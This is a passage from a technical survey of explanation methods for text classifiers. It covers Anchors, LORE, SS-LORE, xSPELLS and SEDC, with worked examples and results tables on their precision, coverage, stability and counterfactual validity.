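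Length is a good stand-in for coverage under some definitions of coverage but not others. If the program alters each word independently with probability 1/2, a set of m words survives with probability 1/2^m. Coverage then depends only on length, and the shortest anchor has the highest coverage. Lopardo and colleagues instead measure coverage as the share of real documents that contain the anchor, so a shorter anchor can have lower coverage than a longer one. For example, a single rare word may occur in one review out of 1,000, while "not" and "bad" occur together in 30. For one restaurant review, they show a four-word anchor, "great", "not", "bad" and "fine", with a coverage of 0.12. Under the first definition, any four words would have a coverage of 0.06.

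The shortcuts in the search seem to make little difference in practice. Lopardo and colleagues compared the official program with a version that checks every set of words and found very similar anchors. Their classifiers used weighted word counts, so the result may not extend to networks that respond to word order. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) adds that the official program isn't designed to find the best anchor. If several short sets qualify, it returns one of them at random, which is one source of the noise in anchors.

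### What the guarantee covers

The precision guarantee applies to texts altered by the perturbation scheme that the user chose. An anchor with a precision of 0.95 can still have many exceptions among these texts. If a text has 20 words and the anchor is one of them, deletion produces 524,288 versions that contain the anchor, and up to 26,214 of these may have a different label. Seldon prints one exception for the film review whose anchor, "flashy", has a precision of 99%. The altered text kept "flashy" but lost "opaque", "vapid" and "exercise", and the classifier labelled it positive.

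Alibi's guarantee is a little weaker than the formula suggests. Its code accepts a rule if its precision in the sample is at least τ and the lower bound is above τ − 0.05. At the usual threshold of 0.95, this only establishes a precision of 0.90 with the stated confidence. A rule with a true precision of 0.93 can therefore pass if the sample is slightly favourable. If the user limits the anchor's length and no rule passes, Alibi returns the best rule that failed, with a warning.

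An anchor's precision guarantees nothing about new texts written by people, because the perturbation scheme may never produce them and the classifier's labels on texts outside the scheme don't affect the precision. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves a stronger result for anchors with a precision below 1: for any finite number of other inputs drawn at random, and any labels assigned to them, some classifier gives exactly those labels and has the same anchor with the same precision. The proof relies on inputs that vary continuously, so that the exceptions can fit into arbitrarily small regions. Deleting words from a text gives a finite number of versions, which limits how many can be exceptions, but we still can't tell from the anchor which ones they are.

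The guarantee doesn't make an anchor unique or necessary either, and on the toy text "good" is neither. It also doesn't ensure the largest possible coverage. With high probability, KL-LUCB ensures that the rules kept in each round are within ε of that round's best candidates. A series of good choices can still lead to a longer anchor than necessary, as it did with "very".

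## Why anchors grow long, noisy or arbitrary

Suppose a text has nine words that each add 1 to a score, and a classifier labels the text positive if the score exceeds a threshold. The program keeps the anchor words and deletes each other word independently with probability 1/2. The score of an altered text is then the number of words left, so the exact precision is easy to calculate.

| Words in the anchor | Precision with a threshold of 5 | Precision with a threshold of 2 |
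|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.4% | 91.0% |
| 1 | 36.3% | 96.5% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 65.6% | 100% |
| 4 | 81.3% | 100% |
| 5 | 93.8% | 100% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% |

The full text scores 9. With a threshold of 5, the label changes once the text loses four words. An anchor then needs six words to reach a precision of 0.95, and five fall just short. If the user accepts a precision of 0.75, four words are enough, but almost one in five altered texts then gets the other label. With a threshold of 2, the text can lose six words and stay positive, and any one of the nine words is enough for an anchor to reach a precision of 0.95.

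Anchors grow long when the input's score is close to the decision boundary, the score at which the label changes, and become arbitrary when the classifier is confident. The one-word anchor also adds little information, since a rule with no words already has a precision of 91%.

The six-word anchor isn't unique either. Because the words have equal weight, all 84 ways of choosing six of the nine have a precision of 100%. Suppose one word, "superb", adds 3 instead of 1, so the full text scores 11. With a threshold of 8, deleting "superb" is enough to change the label, so no anchor without it can have a precision above 50%. With a threshold of 2, each of the nine words still passes on its own, and a program that stops at the first passing set may return any of them. An anchor must therefore include the important words when the prediction is borderline, but can leave them out when it is confident.

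### Long anchors near the boundary

Ribeiro and colleagues give an example of an "overly specific" anchor from census data, not text. A classifier predicted that a man earned more than $50,000 a year, with a probability of only 0.57. His record had 12 entries, and the anchor contained nine of them: age group, sex, race, country, education, occupation, marital status, relationship ("husband") and capital loss. Almost any change to the record reversed the prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that such an anchor applies to few other people and shows little except that the case is borderline. They suggest that LIME's weights may be more useful here, although users may still apply them to the wrong cases. They expect predictions of very rare classes to produce overly specific anchors too.

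Lopardo and colleagues deliberately lengthened anchors by gradually lowering the constant that linear classifiers add to every score, which moved a fixed review closer to the decision boundary. As the prediction became harder, words entered the anchor in order of their contribution to the score.

*ReasonX* (2026) compared anchors with rules from a surrogate decision tree on 100 test cases. It confirmed that a higher precision threshold also lengthens anchors, and found that it lowers their coverage.

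### Ignored words and repeated words

Lopardo and colleagues analysed an idealised version of the method, called exhaustive Anchors, to separate the flaws of the search from those of the definition. It checks every set of words, using each one's exact precision. It keeps the shortest of the sets that reach 0.95 and returns the one with the highest precision, breaking exact ties at random. The altered texts come from the coin flips described earlier, with a separate flip for each occurrence of a word.

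If the classifier ignores a word, the exhaustive version never puts it in an anchor, because the word would make the anchor longer without raising its precision. The default software sometimes includes such words. When Lopardo and colleagues gave the word "indie" a weight of zero in a logistic regression and ran the software 100 times on one text, "indie" still appeared in four anchors. They suspect that shortcuts in the search are the cause.

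The nine-word text shows one way this can happen. If we add a tenth word that contributes nothing to the score and set the threshold to 2, keeping only that word gives a precision of 91%, compared with 96.5% for a useful word. The difference is smaller than the search tolerance of 0.1 in the 2018 paper, so a greedy search may keep the useless word after the first round. That word alone falls below the 0.95 precision threshold, so the search adds a useful word, and the pair passes. The user then sees a two-word anchor in which one word has no effect on the classifier.

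Repeated words can cause the opposite error, in which the anchor omits a word the classifier requires. This happens in the exhaustive version too. Consider a classifier that returns "positive" only if "very" and "good" are both present. For "Food is very good!", the anchor contains both words. If "very" occurs m times and only "good" is in the anchor, an altered text loses its label only when every "very" disappears, which happens with probability 1/2^m. The precision of "good" alone is therefore 93.8% with four occurrences of "very" and 96.9% with five. The fifth occurrence lifts the precision above the threshold, so "very" drops out of the anchor.

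Lopardo and colleagues prove that the last safe number of occurrences is

B = ⌊log₂(1/ε)⌋,

where ε is the share of exceptions that the user allows. (Both letters had other meanings in the search algorithm.) With ε = 0.05, log₂ 20 is about 4.3, so B is 4. Over 100 runs, the official software behaved as predicted, with some variation: "very" usually appeared in the anchor when the text contained it four times and usually disappeared when it occurred five times. A stricter precision threshold of 0.99 only postpones the disappearance to the seventh occurrence.

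If "very" and "good" both occur five times, either word passes alone at 96.9%, and the user sees one of them at random. LIME doesn't have this problem because it deletes all occurrences of a word together. The effect matters little for short texts. The restaurant reviews that Lopardo and colleagues used averaged 11 words, and few words occurred more than three times. Their Yelp reviews averaged 133 words, and one review contained the same word 75 times.

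### Which words enter first

For linear classifiers, the theory predicts the order in which words enter the anchor. Lopardo and colleagues studied classifiers whose input is TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which multiplies the number of times a word occurs in the text by

v = ln( (N + 1) / (N_w + 1) ) + 1.

N is the number of documents in a reference collection, and N_w is the number that contain the word. In a collection of 1,000 documents, v is 7.2 for a word found in one document and 2.6 for a word found in 200. Each occurrence of the word adds λv to the classifier's score, where λ is the word's coefficient.

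Words enter the anchor in decreasing order of λv, with all occurrences of one word added before any of the next, until the precision is high enough. Words that lower the score never enter. In the example, a rare word with a coefficient of 1 contributes 7.2 per occurrence and comes before a common word with a coefficient of 2, which contributes 5.2. The number of occurrences doesn't affect the ranking, so a word that adds 5 once comes before a word that adds 2 three times.

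The proof relies on an approximation of precision,

prec(A) ≈ Φ(M/S),

where M is how far the average score of the altered texts lies above the boundary, S is the standard deviation of their scores, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the nine equal words with a threshold of 5, put the boundary at 5.5, halfway between the highest negative score and the lowest positive one. With four words in the anchor, the average score is 6.5, so M is 1, and S is 1.12. The approximation gives 81.4%, and the exact precision is 81.3%. Putting a word in the anchor raises the average and narrows the spread, and the word with the highest λv does most of both.

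Narrowing the spread helps only if the average is on the positive side. Lopardo and colleagues therefore need a condition on the classifier's constant, which the nine-word text with a threshold of 5 doesn't meet. Their guarantee for the approximation is also weak. Even if all words contribute equally and occur once, the guaranteed maximum error is 7.15 divided by the square root of the number of different words, which falls below five percentage points only for texts with more than 20,000 different words. In simulations, however, the approximation fitted well even for short texts.

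They also tested the ranking on real reviews. They trained logistic regressions on restaurant reviews, Yelp reviews and IMDB film reviews, with accuracies between 85% and 88%. They ran the default software ten times on each review the classifier labelled positive, and compared each anchor with the same number of words from the top of the λv ranking. They measured the overlap by Jaccard similarity, the number of words in both sets divided by the number in either. For example, two sets of three words that share two words score 0.5.

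The average was 0.69 for restaurant reviews, 0.35 for Yelp and 0.32 for IMDB. For reviews that the classifier labelled positive with a probability below 0.75, the averages rose to 0.82, 0.80 and 0.59 respectively. Lopardo and colleagues attribute the difference to how the software chooses randomly between ties, since a confident prediction leaves more short sets that pass, and so more ties.

At the usual precision threshold of 0.95, their stability theorem guarantees that errors below 1.25 percentage points in the estimated precision won't change the anchor (after a slight adjustment of the threshold) if two conditions hold. The best anchor must have a precision of at least 98.75%, and every other passing set of the same length must be at or below 96.25%. The nine-word text with a threshold of 2 fails both conditions, since all nine single words have a precision of 96.5%. Under Lopardo and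 colleagues' general bound, keeping all errors below 1.25 points with 95% confidence requires about 36,000 altered texts per set for an 11-word review. That is a worst-case figure, but it helps explain why anchors vary between runs.

The search for anchors adds more noise on longer texts. On restaurant reviews, the anchors found by the default software and by a version that checked every set of words had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.87 to 0.93 for logistic regressions, perceptrons and random forests. On the longer Yelp reviews, the range was 0.68 to 0.75. The two versions agreed perfectly only on the simplest classifiers, which looked for particular words.

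### The same test on neural networks

A neural network has no fixed coefficient for each word, so Lopardo and colleagues replaced λ with the partial derivative of the network's output with respect to the word's TF-IDF value. This derivative measures how much the output changes when that value increases slightly. If the network is roughly linear around the explained text, its anchors should follow the ranking of words by this derivative times v.

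They repeated the comparison with feed-forward networks of 3, 10 and 20 layers, trained on each of the three review collections to accuracies of about 90%. The table gives the average Jaccard similarity.

| Classifier | Reviews explained | Restaurants | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers | all positive | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 3 layers | probability below 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| 10 layers | all positive | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
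| 10 layers | probability below 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| 20 layers | all positive | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 20 layers | probability below 0.85 | no figure | 0.81 | 0.69 |

The ranking predicts much of what the anchors contain, usually more when the network is less confident. On Yelp, the overlap for the 3-layer network rises from 0.50 to 0.88. One might expect a linear approximation to do worse, because the altered texts lack about half of the words outside the anchor and so aren't especially close to the original.

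Confidence doesn't explain all the results. On Yelp, restricting the test further, to probabilities below 0.75, lowered the overlap from 0.88 to 0.82 for the 3-layer network and from 0.78 to 0.69 for the 10-layer one. Lopardo and colleagues also argue that neural networks are more confident than linear models, which makes the choice of anchor more random. Yet on Yelp and IMDB, overall overlap was higher for all three networks than for the logistic regression, and higher for the deeper networks than for the 3-layer one. The standard deviations are mostly between 0.1 and 0.3, so some of these differences may be noise.

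The amount of variation between runs differed across reviews. For the 10-layer network on restaurant reviews, half of the reviews had the same overlap in all ten runs. The standard deviation of the overlap averaged 0.17 within a review, compared with 0.39 over all runs and reviews.

When the gaps were filled with words from BERT instead of "UNK", the overlap for the 3-layer network on 50 restaurant reviews was 0.83, but the anchors were longer and the search took ten times as long.

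All of these networks took TF-IDF values as input, so word order didn't affect them. The theorems cover only simple word rules and linear classifiers. Lopardo and colleagues conjecture that the ranking extends to any differentiable classifier, but they didn't test a network that reads words in sequence.

Later work on language models has measured the size of anchors rather than their agreement with this ranking. For the 2-billion-parameter language model Gemma 2, *MAnchors* reports an average coverage of 0.17 on film reviews in SST-2 and 0.50 on news articles in AG News. If each word survives with probability 1/2, a coverage of 0.50 corresponds to a single word, so the anchors for news were probably very short. Many words in a news article indicate its topic, so predicting the topic would resemble the example of the nine-word text with a threshold of 2. Short anchors for news may therefore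 be no more informative than the one-word anchors in that example.

### The comparison with LIME

Lopardo and Garreau measured how well anchors and LIME find the words that matter most to a classifier. They used logistic regressions on the same three kinds of reviews, because it is known how much each word contributes to a logistic regression's score. If a review's anchor had N words, they compared it with the N words that contributed most to the score, then compared LIME's N highest-weighted words with those same words. Their ℓ-index is the average Jaccard similarity.

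| | Restaurants | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ-index, LIME | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| ℓ-index, anchors | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Seconds per explanation, LIME | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Seconds per explanation, anchors | 0.19 | 3.83 | 33.87 |

LIME is clearly better on the ℓ-index, but the measure favours LIME in two ways. LIME fits a linear model, and the black box here is linear apart from the final cut-off. The ℓ-index also ranks words by the total contribution of all their occurrences, which matches how LIME deletes words, whereas anchors follow the contribution of a single occurrence. When Lopardo and colleagues ranked words by single-occurrence contribution for logistic regressions in 2023, anchors scored 0.69, 0.35 and 0.32. These are separate experiments, but the comparison suggests that the choice of ranking explains only a small part of the gap between LIME and anchors.

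Ties probably account for much of the rest. If five different words would each be enough and the software picks one at random, it finds the most important word one time in five, so the average score is 0.2 even though every anchor is correct. Lopardo and Garreau acknowledge that an anchor is a sufficient set and need not contain the most important words.

A low ℓ-index still suggests that an anchor may not be a reliable list of the words that mattered. Anchors also leave out evidence against the prediction. In one test, Lopardo and Garreau gave "good" a coefficient of +5 and "love" a coefficient of −1, with zero for all other words. LIME assigned weights to both words, while the anchor contained only "good".

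### Proposed repairs

The simplest way to handle ties is to choose the set with the highest precision among the shortest ones, a step the default software omits. In the example with "superb" and a threshold of 2, this would select "superb" (100% precision) over the other words (96.9%). It wouldn't help with nine equal words, because none is best. Someone with access to the classifier's derivatives could also skip the search and add words in order of derivative times v until the precision is high enough. Lopardo and colleagues recommend this method because it is faster and avoids the randomness of the search, but it no longer treats the classifier as a black box.

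Other proposals change what a rule can contain. *MAnchors* mentions ConLUX, a 2024 method that builds explanations from concepts instead of individual words. Delaunay (2024), in *Explainability for Machine Learning Models*, proposes anchors that also require certain words to be absent. Delaunay found that on some texts the anchor software couldn't reach a precision of 0.95 and returned less precise rules, and attributes this to rules about the words present sometimes not being expressive enough. In principle, though, a rule that requires every word in the text always reaches 0.95, so the search presumably hit a limit first.

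An absent word whose addition would change the label is called a pertinent negative. Delaunay's program can't test every word in the language, so it selects from up to 20 that often occur next to the words of the explained text. It makes altered texts by adding some of these and keeping all the original words. One resulting rule, for a classifier that predicts a tweet's emoji, required "downpour" to be present and "caring" to be absent.

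Delaunay compared this method with the two usual kinds of replacement on ten texts per setting. The table shows averages over four classifiers: a support vector machine, a logistic regression, a neural network and a random forest. F1 combines precision with coverage after dividing coverage by the share of altered texts that keep the label.

| Altered texts | Length, film reviews | F1, film reviews | Length, tweets | F1, tweets |
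|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar words replace the originals | 6.0 | 0.42 | 3.9 | 0.65 |
| A neutral token replaces the originals | 5.0 | 1.00 | 5.2 | 0.36 |
| New words join the originals | 3.4 | 0.88 | 7.2 | 0.91 |

Pertinent negatives gave the shortest rules for film reviews and the longest for tweets, where the classifier predicted one of 20 emojis. Their F1 scores were high on both tasks, but each method's precision and coverage are measured on its own altered texts, so a higher F1 doesn't mean one rule is more accurate than another on the same texts.

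The new rules also address a different question, because every altered text keeps all the original words. Requiring "downpour" to be present therefore excludes nothing, and the precision figure doesn't measure what happens when words are removed. Pertinent negatives can identify additions that would change the label, but they don't solve the problem of long anchors for borderline texts. Delaunay left a version that both adds and removes words to future work.

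## How counterfactual rules are read off a local decision tree

An anchor doesn't tell us what would have changed the prediction. A decision tree trained near the explained case can cover both questions, because some of its paths end in the original label and others in a different one. Guidotti and colleagues based their 2018 method, LORE (Local Rule-based Explanations), on this property. It has four steps:

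1. Generate neighbours of the explained case, half with its label and half with the other label.
2. Train a decision tree on these neighbours as a surrogate for the black box.
3. Report the path that the explained case follows through the tree. This is the decision rule.
4. Find all the paths that end in another label, and report those with the fewest conditions that the explained case doesn't meet. These are the counterfactual rules.

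LORE was designed for tables in which each row is a case, such as a loan applicant with an age, a job and an income. The 2018 version handles only two labels.

### Breeding neighbours on both sides

LORE creates its neighbours with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects the best candidates and varies them. It scores candidates with two fitness functions, one for each half of the neighbourhood:

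fitness₌(z) = I[f(z) = f(x)] + (1 − d(x, z)) − I[z = x]

fitness≠(z) = I[f(z) ≠ f(x)] + (1 − d(x, z)) − I[z = x]

Here x is the explained case, z is a candidate, f is the black box and d is a distance between 0 and 1. I[…] is 1 if the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise. The functions therefore score a candidate higher if it has the wanted label and is close to x, and lower if it is an exact copy of x.

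The toy text "good food not bad" shows how the scores work if a candidate's distance from it is the fraction of its four words missing from the candidate.

| Candidate | Label | Distance | fitness₌ | fitness≠ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "good food not bad" | positive | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "good not bad" | positive | 0.25 | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| "food bad" | negative | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| "food" | negative | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

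Any candidate with the wanted label scores at least 1 and any other candidate scores less, so the label takes priority over closeness. No single deletion makes the toy text negative, so the highest score for a negative text is 1.5, which only "food bad" and "food not" reach.

The algorithm runs once with each function, starting from 500 copies of the explained case and lasting ten generations. In every generation, it selects the fittest candidates and changes some of them by crossover and mutation. Crossover swaps the values of two randomly chosen features between two candidates, so one loan applicant might get another's job and income. Mutation replaces values with new ones, drawn according to how often they occur in real data. Guidotti and colleagues show that the resulting neighbours are denser near the border between the labels than neighbours drawn uniformly at random, which helps the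 tree locate that border.

### Selecting the paths with the fewest unmet conditions

For each path q that ends in another label, LORE computes

nf(q, x) = the number of conditions on q that x does not satisfy.

It keeps the path with the lowest count, or all of them if several are tied.

Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, in *Factual and Counterfactual Explanations for Black-Box Decision Making*, illustrate this with an applicant who is 22, works as a clerk, earns 800 and has no car. The black box refuses the loan. The applicant's path through the local tree gives the decision rule "if age is at most 25, job is clerk and income is at most 900, then deny". Four other paths end in "grant":

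| Path to "grant" | Unmet conditions |
|---|---|
| age at most 25, clerk, income above 900 | 1 (income) |
| age above 17 and at most 25, employer | 1 (job) |
| age above 25, income at most 1,500, has a car | 2 (age, car) |
| age above 25, income above 1,500 | 2 (age, income) |

The paths with one unmet condition become the counterfactual rules. LORE can also construct a counterfactual case by changing only the values that fail those conditions, and by as little as possible. For the income rule, this is the same applicant with an income just above 900.

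The published example shortens the income rule to "if income is above 900, then grant". This is correct for the 22-year-old clerk, but the same tree predicts a refusal for a 30-year-old who earns 1,000 and has no car. Conditions that the applicant already meets don't add to the count, but they still limit where the rule applies.

The count also doesn't measure how hard a change is. Earning slightly more and changing jobs each count as one change, as would a change of race. *Stable and actionable explanations of black-box models through factual and counterfactual rules* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2022) presents the successor to LORE, which lets the user specify features that must stay fixed. Its example is a system that predicts reoffending, for which one counterfactual rule changes the defendant's race. The defendant can't act on that rule, though it may help a judge detect bias.

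### The tree for "good food not bad"

The toy text is small enough to train the tree by hand on all 16 versions. At each step, the algorithm asks about the word that reduces uncertainty about the label the most. It measures uncertainty by entropy,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

where p is the share of positive texts. H is 1 when the labels are evenly split and 0 when all the texts have the same label. Ten of the 16 texts are positive, so the entropy starts at 0.954. Splitting on "good" gives eight texts that are all positive, with an entropy of 0, and eight of which two are positive, with an entropy of 0.811. The average is 0.406, so the information gain is about 0.55. The gain is only 0.05 for "not" or "bad", and zero for "food". (LORE's tree algorithm, C4.5, divides each gain by the entropy of the group sizes. The groups here are equal, so this divides by 1 and changes nothing.)

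The tree therefore splits on "good" first. Every text that contains "good" is positive, so that branch ends there. Among the eight texts without it, "not" and "bad" tie with a gain of 0.31 each. If the algorithm picks "not", the four texts without "not" form a branch that is all negative. A final split on "bad" separates the positive texts from the negative ones among the remaining four.

| Path | Label | Texts | Conditions the explained text doesn't meet |
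|---|---|---|---|
| "good" present | positive | 8 | none |
| "good" absent, "not" present, "bad" present | positive | 2 | "good" absent |
| "good" absent, "not" absent | negative | 4 | "good" absent, "not" absent |
| "good" absent, "not" present, "bad" absent | negative | 2 | "good" absent, "bad" absent |

The decision rule is "if 'good' is present, then positive", which matches the anchor. The explained text fails two conditions on each negative path, so both paths become counterfactual rules. Applying them to the text gives "food bad" and "food not", which the black box labels negative. The one-question tree discussed earlier produced a rule with a single change, but the black box still labeled the resulting text, "food not bad", positive.

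One condition in the last rule is unnecessary. Every text without "good" and "bad" is negative, whether or not "not" is present. The condition appears only because the tree tested "not" before "bad". If the tie had been broken the other way, the unnecessary condition would have been in the other rule. This choice doesn't affect the counterfactual texts, but someone reading the rules might wrongly conclude that "not" helps to make a text negative.

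### How often LORE's counterfactuals held

On the toy text, the tree reproduces the classifier perfectly. Guidotti and colleagues tested LORE on harder cases from three tables: census records for predicting income, defendants' records for predicting reoffending, and borrowers' records for predicting credit risk. The black boxes were support vector machines, random forests and neural networks.

They also trained the same kind of tree on neighbourhoods made in simpler ways. The table gives averages over all datasets and black boxes, with fidelity measured as an F1 score.

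| Neighbourhood | Hit rate | Fidelity | Hit rate of counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm (LORE) | 96.2% | 0.993 | 58.8% |
| 100 nearest real cases | 92.4% | 0.855 | 34.9% |
| Nearest real cases plus random ones | 94.6% | 0.904 | 49.4% |
| The same, thinned by instance selection | 91.6% | 0.869 | 50.1% |
| The same, with the rarer label repeated for balance | 96.8% | 0.965 | 49.1% |

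About four in ten of LORE's counterfactual cases failed to change the black box's label, even though its trees had almost perfect fidelity. One reason is that Guidotti and colleagues measured fidelity on the neighbours they had used to train the tree, and a tree usually does well on its training data. Another is probably that LORE places the counterfactual case just past the tree's border. If the tree switches to "grant" at an income of 900 but the black box switches at 950, the black box still refuses an applicant with an income of 901. The two models would disagree only on incomes between 900 and 950, so fidelity would barely drop.

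LORE's genetic algorithm helped most with the counterfactuals. Repeating cases with the rarer label instead gave a slightly higher hit rate on the explained cases, but the resulting counterfactuals held about ten percentage points less often. LORE's counterfactual rules were also short, requiring an average of 1.8 changes on the credit data.

Guidotti and colleagues also compared LORE with LIME on the explained cases, giving LIME whichever number of features from two to ten scored best. LORE had the higher hit rate in six of the nine combinations of dataset and black box. LIME did clearly better in one, the neural network on census data, where its hit rate was 99.8% and LORE's was 91.8%.

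LORE's decision rules also varied less between runs than anchors did. For the support vector machines and neural networks, the average Jaccard similarity between the features in the rules over ten runs on the same case ranged from 0.69 to 0.87 for LORE and from 0.32 to 0.79 for anchors. LORE's 2022 successor tries to reduce the variation further by generating several neighbourhoods for each case, training a tree on each, and merging the trees into one before extracting rules.

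### What changes when the features are words

A row in a table has a value for each of perhaps a dozen features, but a text has no such columns. Guidotti and colleagues suggested converting texts into tags or concepts that would fit in a table, but left this to future work. Lam and colleagues used the words directly in SS-LORE, their version for restaurant reviews. Its tree has a yes-or-no feature for every different word in the dataset, so there are thousands of features, and almost all of them are "no" for any given review.

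The genetic algorithm doesn't suit this format because swapping features between two lists of words produces another list, and a classifier that responds to word order needs a sentence. SS-LORE therefore generates 5,000 neighbours per review by similarity-based sampling, which keeps the original sentence structure. But this sampling doesn't push the labels towards balance, as LORE's second fitness function does. Fewer than 1% of the neighbours are neutral, so the tree has few examples of neutral reviews.

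SS-LORE also uses C4.5, but with three labels and a maximum tree depth of five, so no rule can have more than five conditions. Without this limit, rules could become much longer, because the sampler chooses among 50 replacements for each word. The neighbourhood of a 20-word review could contain up to 1,000 different words, and the tree could split on any of them. The limit keeps the rules readable, but the tree may stop before it has separated the labels.

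The selection step is the same as in LORE, but it is easier to interpret for text because each unmet condition means adding or removing one word. With three labels, however, the step compares the paths to both other labels together, so if the nearest negative path needs one change and the nearest neutral path needs two, the user gets no rule for "neutral".

Turning a rule back into a sentence is harder. Lam and colleagues explain a classifier's negative label for a review that describes the food as a bit pricey "considering the restaurant is n't a fancy place". (The dataset writes "n't" as a separate word.) A counterfactual rule for this review predicts "positive" if "fancy" and "place" are present and "n't" is absent. The review fails only the last condition, and deleting "n't" leaves a grammatical sentence. But deleting "was" from "the appetizer was interesting" leaves a fragment. When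 a rule requires adding a word, it doesn't specify where. The position can affect the prediction because these classifiers judge the sentiment towards one thing mentioned in the sentence, such as the restaurant, and process the words to its left and right separately.

During training, the condition "word absent" also means that the sampler has replaced the word with a similar one, such as "delicious" with "tasty". The tree therefore learns the effect of replacing the word. If someone tests the rule by deleting the word instead, the classifier receives a kind of text that was absent from the tree's training data. This may be one reason why SS-LORE's counterfactual rules had much lower hit rates than its decision rules.

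### Example sentences in place of rules

Lampridis, Guidotti and Ruggieri (2020), in *Explaining Sentiment Classification with Synthetic Exemplars and Counter-Exemplars*, avoid the problem of editing sentences by giving the tree vectors instead of words. Their method, xSPELLS, uses a variational autoencoder, which converts texts into vectors and back, like the autoencoder in XPROA. Its training also discourages regions of the vector space (the latent space) where vectors don't correspond to any sensible text. This makes vectors picked at random more likely to produce readable sentences.

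The method works as follows:

1. Convert the explained text into a vector of 500 numbers.
2. Generate 600 random vectors and keep the 200 nearest to it.
3. Turn these vectors back into texts and ask the black box for their labels. If fewer than 40% have the rarer label, add artificial examples of it.
4. Train a decision tree on the vectors and find the path that the explained text follows.
5. Show the five nearest texts that follow the same path and have the same label, called exemplars.
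6. Show the five nearest texts that leave this path and have another label, called counter-exemplars.

The program also lists the five most frequent words in each group. It doesn't show the tree's rules, because their conditions concern individual numbers in the vector, which have no readable meaning. Lampridis and colleagues say that translating such rules into rules about text is challenging.

xSPELLS selects its counter-exemplars from texts that the black box has already given another label, so they are valid by construction. This is an advantage over LORE, which constructs its counterfactual case from the tree and may produce one that the black box labels differently. However, the counter-exemplars in xSPELLS may differ from the explained text in almost every word. For a negative film review that describes a debut as "eminently forgettable", the exemplars include "This extremely unfunny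 movie in at 80min", and the counter-exemplars include "A story of musical and character and love". These examples show that the classifier associates the texts with different sentiments, but not which change to the original review would make the classifier label it positive. LORE's count of unmet conditions is meant to identify such a change, but xSPELLS uses distance in the latent space instead.

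Lampridis and colleagues tested xSPELLS on 5,593 tweets labelled as hateful or neutral and 10,660 short film reviews labelled as positive or negative. The black boxes were random forests and neural networks, which had accuracies of 93% and 85% on the tweets but only 67% and 63% on the reviews. The table compares the average fidelity of xSPELLS and LIME.

| Texts | Black box | LIME | xSPELLS |
|---|---|---|---|
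| Hate speech | random forest | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Hate speech | neural network | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Film reviews | random forest | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Film reviews | neural network | 0.91 | 0.97 |

These figures make xSPELLS look better than they should. The two surrogates imitated the black box on different texts. By the paper's definition, the xSPELLS tree is also scored on the neighbours it was trained on. With 500 numbers to choose from and only 200 neighbours, a tree can fit almost any pattern of labels, including an accidental one.

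The quality of the autoencoder is a more basic limitation. Lampridis and colleagues acknowledge that the method's performance depends strictly on the autoencoder, which they trained on 1,048 tweets for hate speech and 1,998 texts for film reviews. The average distance between a text and its reconstruction was 0.26 for hate speech and 0.59 for film reviews, where 0 means the same words in the same proportions and 1 means no words in common. For many film reviews, the neighbourhood therefore surrounds a text quite unlike the one the user asked about.

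xSPELLS and LIME gave similar texts about equally consistent explanations. Each scored better in two of the four combinations, and only one difference was statistically significant.

To estimate whether the examples would help people, the experiment used a program instead of human readers. The program received some exemplars and counter-exemplars and gave the explained text the label of whichever example was most similar in wording. Its labels matched the black box's more often with these examples than with random training texts, and one or two examples of each kind were enough. But the program only had to guess the original label, so the test didn't measure whether a reader could predict the effect of changing a word.

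## Counterfactual texts found by querying the model directly

A counterfactual rule read off a decision tree may not hold for the black box, and LORE's rules were often wrong. Other methods edit the text and run the black box on each result until the label changes. Any counterfactual text they find is therefore valid, but the search may fail and leave the user with no explanation.

### Removing words until the label changes

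The simplest edit is deletion. Martens and Provost (2014), in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, define an explanation as a set E of words from a document D such that

f(D without E) ≠ f(D), and f(D without E′) = f(D) for every smaller set E′ inside E,

where f is the black box. The second condition keeps out unnecessary words. The toy text "good food not bad" has two such sets, "good" with "not" and "good" with "bad". Deleting "good", "food" and "not" also changes the label, but "food" is unnecessary, so this set doesn't qualify.

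Their search algorithm, SEDC, works as follows:

1. Delete each word in turn, with all its occurrences, and report any word whose deletion changes the label.
2. Among the sets that didn't change the label, pick the one whose deletion moved the classifier's score furthest towards another label.
3. Add each remaining word to this set and test the results, skipping any set that contains an explanation already found.
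4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for up to 30 rounds.

Martens and Provost prove that this search finds an explanation of the smallest possible size for a linear classifier with two labels. There is no such guarantee for other classifiers. The toy classifier returns only labels, and deleting any one word leaves the label unchanged, so the search has no basis for choosing which word to expand first. It might start with "food" and end up reporting the three-word set. Martens and Provost describe a clean-up step that drops unnecessary words, though their experiments never needed it.

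Martens and Provost tested SEDC on 25,706 web pages, containing 73,730 different words, that an advertising firm wanted to screen for adult content. With a limit of 30 words per explanation, SEDC explained 84% of the pages for a linear support vector machine and 82% for a nonlinear one. The smallest explanations averaged 15.1 words for the linear classifier and 11.1 for the nonlinear one. Finding the first explanation took about 3 seconds for the linear classifier and 169 for the nonlinear one, which was much slower to run. They also trained a decision tree to imitate the classifier on the whole collection. The tree had 327 nodes and a fidelity of only 87%, though imitating a classifier locally is easier.

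SEDC often failed because a page contained so much evidence for its label that removing 30 words did not change it. Confident predictions tend to have long removal sets but short anchors. In the earlier example of nine equal words, a threshold of 2 makes any single word a sufficient anchor, but the label changes only after seven deletions. With a threshold of 5, the anchor needs six words and the counterfactual only four. SEDC explained the classifier's mistakes more easily than its correct answers. It explained 90.3% of the pages wrongly labelled as adult, using 9.2 words on average, and 76.0% of those correctly labelled as adult, using 15.3.

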